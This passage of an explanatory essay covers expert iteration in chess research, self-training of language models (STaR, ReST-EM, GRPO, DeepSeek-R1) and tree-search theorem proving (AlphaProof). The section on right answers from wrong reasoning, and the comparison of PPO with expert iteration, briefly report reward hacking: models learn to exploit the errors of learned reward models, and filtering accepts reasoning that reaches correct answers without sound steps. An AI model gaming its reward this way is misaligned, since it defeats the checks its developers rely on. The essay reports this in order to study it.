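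Whether 100 points is a small loss depends on the comparison. By the Elo formula, the hurried Kasparov would score 36% against the unhurried one. The same drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth, still far above almost every other player.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments of blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Skill differences shrank in blitz, but less among stronger players. Burns had predicted this pattern if strong players rely more on fast processes.

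A high correlation means that the same people do well at both speeds, but it doesn't measure how much worse they play in blitz. If everyone's play dropped by 300 points, the correlation could still be perfect. Blitz also leaves time for some search. Five minutes allows 7.5 seconds a move in a 40-move game, and calculating quickly helps a player at any time limit.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured the quality of the moves directly in 2003. They compared games between the same top grandmasters at normal speed with rapid and blindfold games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco. In blindfold chess the players can't see the board. A chess program counted blunders, which in general meant moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice:

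| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst concluded that extra time for analysis matters more than Chase, Gobet and Simon had allowed. Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, and he argues that the increase would have been larger if they had relied mainly on search. He also points out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters, and that the statistical test treated moves from the same game as independent.

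However, programs that rely almost entirely on search also lose strength slowly when they have less time. In Hex, for example, doubling the plain tree search's simulations added only about 40 Elo. If each halving lowers strength by the same amount, cutting the simulations to a sixth would lower it by about 100 Elo, as much as Kasparov lost. Hex is a different game and the extrapolation is rough, but a modest loss under time pressure is still weak evidence that players rely on recognition.

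### Quick judgements and second thoughts

Other experiments compare the first move players think of with the one they choose after more thought. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, published by Jerad Moxley and others in 2012, that gave players five minutes for each position. Stronger players named better moves at the start, and in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on their first choice. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. Chassy and colleagues caution that players usually study a position for a couple of minutes before proposing a move, so the first move they mention may already reflect some calculation.

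The type of position also seems to matter. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) asked players to choose a move quickly, then suggest other candidates, and then give their best move. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Tactics were also the ChessBench transformer's main weakness against chess programs.

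Chassy and colleagues tried to leave players as little time to calculate as possible. They showed 56 positions, for five seconds each, to 63 players ranging from candidate masters to the world elite, including eight rated above 2,700. The players rated each position on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared these ratings with a chess program's. Stronger players' first impressions of who was winning were much more accurate, and Elo accounted for 44% of the variance in players' errors.

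Players had five seconds to judge each position, which is roughly the task of a value network, and people seem to need some time for it. Players at all levels judged positions with about 25 pieces less accurately than positions with about 16. This fits the theory that players build up an impression from chunks better than it fits a rival theory that experts grasp the whole board at once. Strong players can also calculate a little in five seconds, so the experiment doesn't completely separate recognition from calculation.

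### Practice and planning depth in a new game

These studies compare skilled players with less skilled ones. To see what practice changes, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, taught people a new game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $10^{16}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to solve it in their head, but it is simple enough that a computer can model how individuals play.

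The model resembles the programs in this literature. It evaluates a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and giving each a weight. It then builds a tree of continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look bad. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random noise and sometimes omits a feature. The researchers fitted the model to each participant and tested it on moves left out of the fitting. It predicted 41% of them exactly, well above chance. It also predicted, less precisely, how long participants would think and which squares they would look at, which is some evidence that they were searching.

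Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. They gained about 90 Elo, and the fitted models changed in three ways:

| What changed | Effect on playing strength |
|---|---|
| Players looked further ahead, by about a quarter of a move more each session | +36 Elo |
| They overlooked fewer features | +46 Elo |
| Their feature weights became slightly less accurate | −7 Elo |

The players also moved faster in later sessions, so taking longer doesn't explain their deeper planning. In a separate memory test, stronger players were better at rebuilding the features the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice sharpens players' perception of these features, which lets them evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead.

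In the laboratory, players' quick evaluations didn't improve, although expert iteration would lead us to expect better evaluations as well as deeper search. They did improve among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games of a mobile version. The correlation between their evaluations and the true values started at 0.48 and rose by about 0.05, to roughly where the laboratory participants had started. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the laboratory group may have had little left to learn about such simple features. They expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess or Go, where many of the important ones aren't obvious.

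The improvement in the mobile game doesn't show that players learned from their own search. They might have learned from wins and losses, as REINFORCE does. The model also evaluates positions with a fixed list of features, so a newly learned pattern could appear in its estimates as deeper planning, although the main results held up in alternative versions of the model. Depth and strength are also less closely linked than the table suggests. In another experiment, people who had 20 seconds per move planned more deeply than those who had 5, but they didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more. Van Opheusden and colleagues say that their results don't explain how experience produces expertise, and they name AlphaZero as a promising model of that process.

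### Does practised reasoning become automatic?

Cognitive scientists call the general idea *amortized inference*. In 2014, Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman argued that the brain would waste effort working out every probability from scratch, since many questions share parts. They proposed that people store the results of earlier reasoning and combine them to answer new questions. In their experiments, people answered a complex question faster if they had already answered a simpler one that formed part of it, and their first answer helped predict the second.

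Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found something similar in 2018 with questions about what a scene is likely to contain. The structure of one question influenced people's answers to the next only if the two were related. In 2020 they extended the idea from reusing single answers to learning a general mapping from questions to answers. Such a mapping has limited capacity, so it should be most accurate for common kinds of question. On this theory, some human errors in judging probabilities have the same cause as KataGo's trouble with rings, which rarely matter in normal games.

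Reusing an answer a minute later is very different from building a skill over years. A study by Marcos Economides and colleagues (2015) comes closer to testing whether practised planning becomes automatic. Participants made two choices in sequence. Each option in the first choice usually led to one of two second choices but occasionally led to the other, and the second choice sometimes earned a reward. Suppose an option leads to its unusual second choice and the participant is rewarded. A person acting from habit would repeat that option, while a person who plans would switch to the other one, because it leads to the rewarded second choice more often.

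Earlier work had found that people plan less in this task when they have to do something else at the same time. Economides and colleagues found that the distraction no longer impaired planning in people who had practised the task beforehand. Planning depended less on working memory after practice, which made it more like a Type 1 process by Evans and Stanovich's definition.

The participants' choices still reflected how the task worked, so practice had not reduced planning to a habit of repeating whatever had been rewarded. They might have learned a rule that gives the planner's answer, or they might have been planning as before with less effort. As with a raw network, the choices alone don't distinguish the two. The task is also tiny compared with chess. A closer test of the analogy would have some players calculate deeply in one type of position while others spend the same time studying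 the answers. It would then compare the two groups' five-second judgements of new positions of that type.

### Learning from few games and deciding when to think

People develop intuition from much less data than expert iteration needs. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master needs thousands of hours of practice. At one game an hour, 10,000 hours would be 10,000 games, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its shorter run. The users of the four-in-a-row app gained about 90 Elo within 100 games. In the study by Schut and colleagues, a few puzzles helped four grandmasters find more of AlphaZero's moves. But people bring knowledge from elsewhere, and chess players also learn from books, teachers and other people's games, none of which AlphaGo Zero had.

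People also decide how long to think. *Science of Chess*, a blog series, describes a study that estimated how much extra thought helps in a given position. The researchers had Stockfish choose one move after a very shallow search and another after a depth-15 search, then measured how much better the second move was. According to the study's title, time spent thinking in online chess "reflects the value of computation". AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, ran 1,600 simulations for every move in training, however easy the move was. Chess engines manage their time in tournaments, but the training loop doesn't teach the network when more search would help.

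This habit of choosing when to think makes human thinking times hard to interpret. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analysed professional chess games move by move. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that the data covered more than 215,000 moves by players rated at least 2,500, excluding each player's first 15 moves, which might come from memory. Players were more likely to find the move Stockfish rated best when they moved quickly, even after the researchers adjusted for several measures of the position's difficulty. Yet players with more time available chose better moves.

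Both can be true if players stop thinking once one move clearly stands out. If they recognize a good move, they check it briefly and play it. Otherwise, they think longer and still go wrong more often, because the position is hard for them in a way the engine's measures don't capture. Players rely on intuition mainly where it works, so their quick moves aren't evidence that intuition beats calculation.

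## Language models trained on their own filtered answers

Developers run expert iteration on language models with a much simpler search than AlphaGo Zero's. The model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then writes the answers for the next round. The apprentice is the model answering once, and the expert is the same model with several attempts and a verifier.

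Unlike a tree search, this expert doesn't use the results of one attempt to improve the next. It also usually can't be used after training, because it filters answers by comparing the model's final answer with a known one, which a new problem doesn't have. Formal proofs are an exception, since a proof checker can verify them without an answer key.

### What eight attempts find

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, that is 0.83 for a problem the model solves 20% of the time and 0.08 for one it solves 1% of the time. Suppose the training set has 100 problems at each of three levels:

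| Chance of solving in one attempt | Problems with a correct answer | Correct answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 720 |
| 20% | 83 | 160 |
| 1% | 8 | 8 |

The hardest problems are a third of the set but supply less than 1% of the training data. Keeping only one correct answer per problem raises their share to about 4%, but 92 of them still contribute nothing. Sampling more attempts takes a lot of compute. A problem with a 1% success rate needs about 178 attempts to have the same chance of being solved as a problem with a 20% success rate has in eight. Retraining can take less compute. If practice on the easier problems raises the model's success rate on a hard one from 1% to 5%, eight attempts in the next round have a 34% chance of solving it.

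### STaR, formal proofs and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it about ten worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained on it, and used the resulting model to generate reasoning for the next round. Each round of training started from the original model to limit overfitting.

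STaR made only one attempt per problem, so the model could not learn from problems it failed. To address this, STaR added *rationalization*, which showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to give answers directly. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger trained on answers alone. On school mathematics problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct training, and rationalization barely helped.

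In the addition experiments, the model solved harder problems as the loop repeated. Without rationalization, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter verifier. Its 774-million-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The expert also searched over possible proof steps. A prover has no opponent that improves along with it, so the researchers replaced self-play with a large set of statements of varied difficulty. The loop can use statements without known proofs, although most of the statements came from Lean's main mathematics library, which includes human-written proofs.

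"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" (2022) used expert iteration to train a language model to prove theorems. The training problems included 5,600 generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, and proofs were supplied only for 100 separate, easy ones. Expert iteration eventually proved six inequalities at the hardest level, while a control that kept searching without retraining proved none. On competition problems that the model hadn't trained on, the share solved in one search rose from 25.9% to 29.6%. The model still couldn't reliably chain more than two or three difficult steps.

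In *ReST-EM*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried the method on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they retrained from the original model each time.

Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both the smaller and the larger model they tested. The larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so repeating the loop worked better than sampling more at the start. In programming, however, a second round worsened results on new problems, even as results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues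 suspect overfitting to the small problem set.

They also compared the model's own solutions with human-written ones, using one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. The model learned more from its own. They suggest that its solutions are easier to imitate because they are closer to what it would naturally write. Every training example here is something the model has already produced at least once, whereas in expert iteration with games an apprentice has to learn moves it would not have chosen.

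### Filtering as a policy gradient

Training on accepted answers is closely related to REINFORCE, the method that Anthony and colleagues compared with expert iteration in Hex. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the model's probability of writing answer $y$ to some problem, and let the reward $r(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer,

$$P=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

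Since $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, its slope with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla P=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

Only correct answers contribute to this average, and each adds $\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$, the direction in which supervised training on that answer would move the model. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, one small training step on the accepted answers is therefore, on average, a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

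The match is exact only for the first step. After that, the answers come from an older version of the model, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps collecting new ones. Singh and colleagues describe the whole round as *expectation-maximization*, a classical two-step method in statistics. Filtering creates the target

$$q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y)\,r(y)}{P},$$

which removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Training then fits the model to $q$. If the new model fits these targets better than the old one did, the total of $\log P$ over the training problems can't fall. As with the policy improvement theorem, the guarantee doesn't cover new problems, which is why the programming results could get worse.

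Limiting the number of correct answers kept per problem gives harder problems more weight. If every problem contributes the same number of correct answers, the average step follows $\nabla\log P=\nabla P/P$, where $P$ is the model's success rate on the problem. The plain policy gradient follows $\nabla P$, so the limit multiplies a problem's weight by $1/P$, which is 100 at a 1% success rate and 5 at a 20% success rate.

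Filtering throws away the information in wrong answers, but many later methods use it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every difference from the mean is zero and the problem has no effect, whereas unrestricted filtering would take eight training examples from it. GRPO therefore shifts training away from problems the model has mastered, although the model still learns nothing from problems where every attempt fails.

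### Comparisons with other reinforcement learning

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared filtering with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a value function and limits how far each update can move the model. They used Llama-2 models on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. These are the percentages of problems solved with one answer, when the only reward was for a correct result:

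| Test and starting point | Model size | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | 7 billion | 48% | 44% |
| | 13 billion | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 7 billion | 31% | 32% |
| | 13 billion | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 7 billion | 58% | 44% |
| | 13 billion | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration did about as well as PPO or better in every comparison. Starting from a model already trained on human solutions, it used roughly ten times as many sampled answers as PPO, but both took about a day because PPO needed more memory. On GSM8K, cutting the samples per problem from 96 to 4 in each round removed most of the difference in sample use and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

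Expert iteration may have done as well as PPO because neither method explored much. Havrilla and colleagues found that both mostly produced the kinds of solution the pretrained model already favoured. The problems were also deterministic, and the answer check was reliable. The researchers note that PPO has done better in earlier work on human preferences, where a learned model supplies the reward and training can exploit its mistakes. PPO penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point, while their form of expert iteration has no such protection.

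*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reported similar results across six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. The six did not include filtered self-training, so how it compares with a well-tuned GRPO is less certain.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training recipe that combines filtering and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO alone. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules rewarded correct results and the required format. This training is an example of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

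R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Another model then tidied them up, with human annotators providing examples and checking the results. DeepSeek used this data to prepare a new model for reinforcement learning. Later, DeepSeek sampled and filtered answers again to build a much larger training set, with about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

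| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces (programming) rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Small set of filtered, rewritten answers | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Large filtered set with general data | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
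| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

STaR improved the model's reasoning through filtering, whereas R1 improved it mostly through reinforcement learning and used filtering to help turn the results into a readable, general-purpose model. The first filtered set lowered R1's AIME score, which DeepSeek attributes to the set's small size. The score rose four points with the second set, but that set also introduced new kinds of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

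DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 of these curated examples, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and reports that they outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the distilled models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and programming.

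This is ordinary distillation because, as in ChessBench, the teacher stays fixed and the student is never used to build a better expert. ReST-EM had found a similar result on a smaller scale, when the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's filtered answers than from its own. A stronger teacher solves more of the hard problems, so its filtered data covers more of them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, calls R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a similar recipe. Filtering therefore remained a standard part of training in 2025, between or after stages of reinforcement learning. It is harder to establish how much filtering goes into the strongest models of late 2026, because leading labs publish less about their training.

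Filtered sampling can still be useful when answers are slow to check, because the developer can collect and check them before training on them. Reinforcement learning needs new results for each update, so slow checks delay training. Checking a solution to a software engineering task can take a long time, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks for this reason. It named filtered sampling as one possible solution.

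### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. This can easily happen on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five choices. A model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time, so in eight attempts it would get at least one correct answer on 83% of the questions. The chance is the same for a problem the model really solves 20% of the time, so filtering by final answer doesn't distinguish the two cases.

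Some of the answers STaR accepted merely restated the question. The model would write that the answer must have a certain property, assert that one of the options had it, and choose that option. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling more varied answers produced more correct results with bad reasoning. Training on these samples eventually made the written steps meaningless in tasks where those steps matter most. Singh and colleagues avoided rationalization because in early tests it greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. Rationalization shows the model the answer, so the model can write towards it without solving the problem.

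Numerical answers are harder to guess. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning, so the model could solve them properly. But a filter that checked only the final answer would also have accepted any correct answers with unsound reasoning.

Lean avoids most of this trouble by checking the whole proof, so a lucky guess at the conclusion does not pass. But the formal statement still has to mean what its author intended, and most tasks have no such checker. DeepSeek left ordinary-language proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it found that models learn to exploit their errors during long training.

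Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that data a model generates for itself remains tied to the model's own errors. KataGo's training had the same weakness, since both players in its self-play games misjudged rings of stones. A reliable verifier gives a language model an outside check on its answers, but not on any reasoning the verifier doesn't examine.

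### Losing rare solutions

In theory, filtering doesn't favour one correct solution over another, because the target $q$ preserves their proportions, but in practice the model trains on a small sample. Suppose it solves a problem by a common method in 19% of attempts and by a rare one in 1%. Eight attempts include the rare method only 8% of the time, so most rounds would train the model on the common method alone. The rare method then becomes rarer, even if it would have worked better on a different problem.

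Researchers look for this loss with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. In one of Yue and colleagues' RLVR runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only a little of the loss.

Filtered self-training doesn't always have this effect. After ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model beat the original at every $k$ that Singh and colleagues tested, although the gain was usually largest at $k=1$. Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration raised the smaller model's pass@96 on GSM8K from 72% to 80%. However, the model that scored 72% had trained for four passes over the human solutions, and stopping after two passes gave 76%. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from recovering variety that the earlier training had removed.

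ReST-EM used only a few rounds, restarted from the original model each time, and kept several solutions per problem. These choices should all help preserve variety. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the contrast with RLVR may have other causes.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

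For example, suppose the original model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after training it solves A 60% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solves 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made existing solutions more likely but added no fundamentally new ones. The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning, though this check used only two competition problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its original model at every $k$, which suggests that it had learned new methods from R1.

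On this account, RLVR amortizes repeated sampling: the model makes many attempts in training so that one attempt is enough later. Yue and colleagues measure the remaining gap by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the original model's pass@256, much as chess researchers compare a network's play with and without search. For the six algorithms, the gap on new problems was between 42.6 and 43.9 points. The comparison with chess is loose because checking 256 attempts against an answer key also counts lucky guesses, and because the trained model reasons in writing, over many forward passes. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, so it didn't learn to do the same work in fewer steps.

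The strongest reason to doubt that reliability and ability are separate is that long tasks depend on many short ones. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its ability as measured by pass@256 would be almost zero. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before this practice, but no realistic amount of sampling would have found the whole solution.

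STaR's progress from shorter to longer sums fits this account. After practice on longer sums, the model also solved many with nine or ten digits, lengths it had never trained on. The clearest example comes from Polu and colleagues, whose retrained model proved inequalities that continued searching had missed. Their control made a limited number of attempts, so it might also have found those proofs with much more searching. Even with easier levels to learn from, the retrained model proved only six of the 800 inequalities at that level. Benchmarks without such a range of difficulty may give a model little chance to build up from one level to the next. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

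*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a method designed to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve in many attempts, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems and harder ones, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Training can therefore expand what a model solves even by Yue and colleagues' measure, but the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model can expand its range by filtering its own answers.

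## Tree search distilled into language models

Tree search can return to the last good step of a half-finished solution and use its remaining computation there, which filtered self-training can't do. Researchers have therefore reintroduced tree search into language model training. It has worked best for formal proofs, where a program can check every step, and has been harder to use for ordinary written reasoning.

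### From board moves to proof steps

A Lean user builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that if $n\le m$ then $n+k\le m+k$. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two, the case $k=0$ and the step from $k$ to $k+1$, and the proof is finished only when both are proved.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, adapted AlphaZero's search to theorem proving. They list three differences from board games. First, the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so a language model has to propose a few candidates. Second, a chess program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but a prover has to prove every subgoal. Third, a slightly inferior move rarely loses a game of Go, whereas a bad tactic often leaves a goal that cannot be proved. Their search estimates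 the chance of proving each subgoal and multiplies the estimates. A tactic that leaves two subgoals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore scores 0.09, lower than a tactic that leaves a single subgoal with a chance of 0.3.

The best training target also differed from AlphaZero's. In Metamath, another proof language, the system proved 51.6% of validation theorems within eight searches when trained with an AlphaZero-style target, which teaches the network the tactics that the search favoured at every well-visited goal. Training only on the shortest proof found for each theorem raised this to 68.6%. The system had practised on the statements of those theorems, and on theorems it had never seen the gap was much smaller, 57.4% against 54.4%. The AlphaZero-style target probably works less well here because a popular tactic in a failed proof search may not lead to a proof, whereas a popular move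 in Go is usually decent.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the same idea on a far larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a Lean proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A goal that splits into two branches needing 4 and 20 more tactics counts as 20 steps from being proved. Counting only the longest branch encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty, and the search concentrates on the subgoal that looks hardest.

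AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any part of it. It samples extra tactics at goals the search visits often, and merges tactics that lead to the same Lean state.

Training had four stages:

1. *Pretraining.* The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)
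2. *Imitation.* It learned from about 300,000 tactics in human-written Lean proofs.
3. *Translation.* To supply statements for practice, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.
4. *The main loop.* AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, trained on what it found, and searched again with the improved network.

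The translator got only 60% of a test set of Olympiad problems right in one attempt, but AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems, because each was a precise statement that was either provable or not. The loop favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It also gave a statement more search after each failure, up to a limit.

AlphaProof's network trained only on the tactics in proofs and disproofs that its search found. In this respect it is closer to filtered self-training than to AlphaGo Zero, which learned from every game, won or lost, and from the visit counts at every move. AlphaProof's tree search mainly serves to find proofs that independent attempts would miss.

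The network seems to have learned to do much of what the search did. AlphaProof's final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach with far more search. With two minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip, AlphaProof solved 96.3% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. HyperTree Proof Search had solved 41.0%, though AlphaProof's test used a corrected version of the set.

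### Training on one problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof runs the training loop again for that problem alone, which Hubert and colleagues call *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. AlphaProof then uses the most promising variants as seeds for more, until it has hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on these and the original problem together.

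| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems (no geometry) | Putnam problems (university level) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The training serves only one problem, unlike in ordinary amortization, and the network uses what it learns from the easier variants to guide its search on the hard one. The result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the one in the second. The training also helps unevenly, since the fully trained system solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

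At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two programs scored 28 out of 42 points, which earned a silver-medal score one point below gold. The conditions differed from the contest's because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and each of AlphaProof's proofs took two to three days of extra training. For some problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

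Other systems have since surpassed this result. At the 2025 IMO, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language, and by autumn 2026 AI systems were settling old open problems in complexity theory. AlphaProof is still the best-documented case of AlphaZero's loop working on a language-like task, but strong mathematical reasoning doesn't require searching over Lean tactics.

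### Why ordinary text is harder to search

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. With that vocabulary, a 24-token passage has $10^{120}$ possible versions, which equals Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. The model gives nearly all of these a negligible probability because they are nonsense, but the same sensible step can still be worded in thousands of ways, so a search can easily waste simulations on paraphrases. AlphaProof can merge tactics that lead to the same state, but there is no simple test for whether two English sentences leave an argument at the same point.

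Programmers therefore search over longer chunks of text and must choose their length. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during a language model's reinforcement learning, sets each step at 256 tokens and allows about 64 steps per solution. In its tests of lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

The other difficulty is evaluation. A finished solution can be checked against an answer key, but tree search also requires a way to judge whether an unfinished one is worth continuing. DeepSeek ran into both problems when it tried tree search early in the development of R1. The model tagged its reasoning steps, a search guided by a pretrained value model looked for answers, and DeepSeek trained both models on the results before the next round. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that limiting how far each branch could grow made the search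 manageable but could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model influenced every step, and DeepSeek couldn't train one precise enough to produce the repeated improvement that made AlphaGo Zero strong. The report gives no scores for this attempt and says the failure doesn't rule out the approach. It also says that tree search can still improve answers when it has a good value model from the start.

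### rStar-Math

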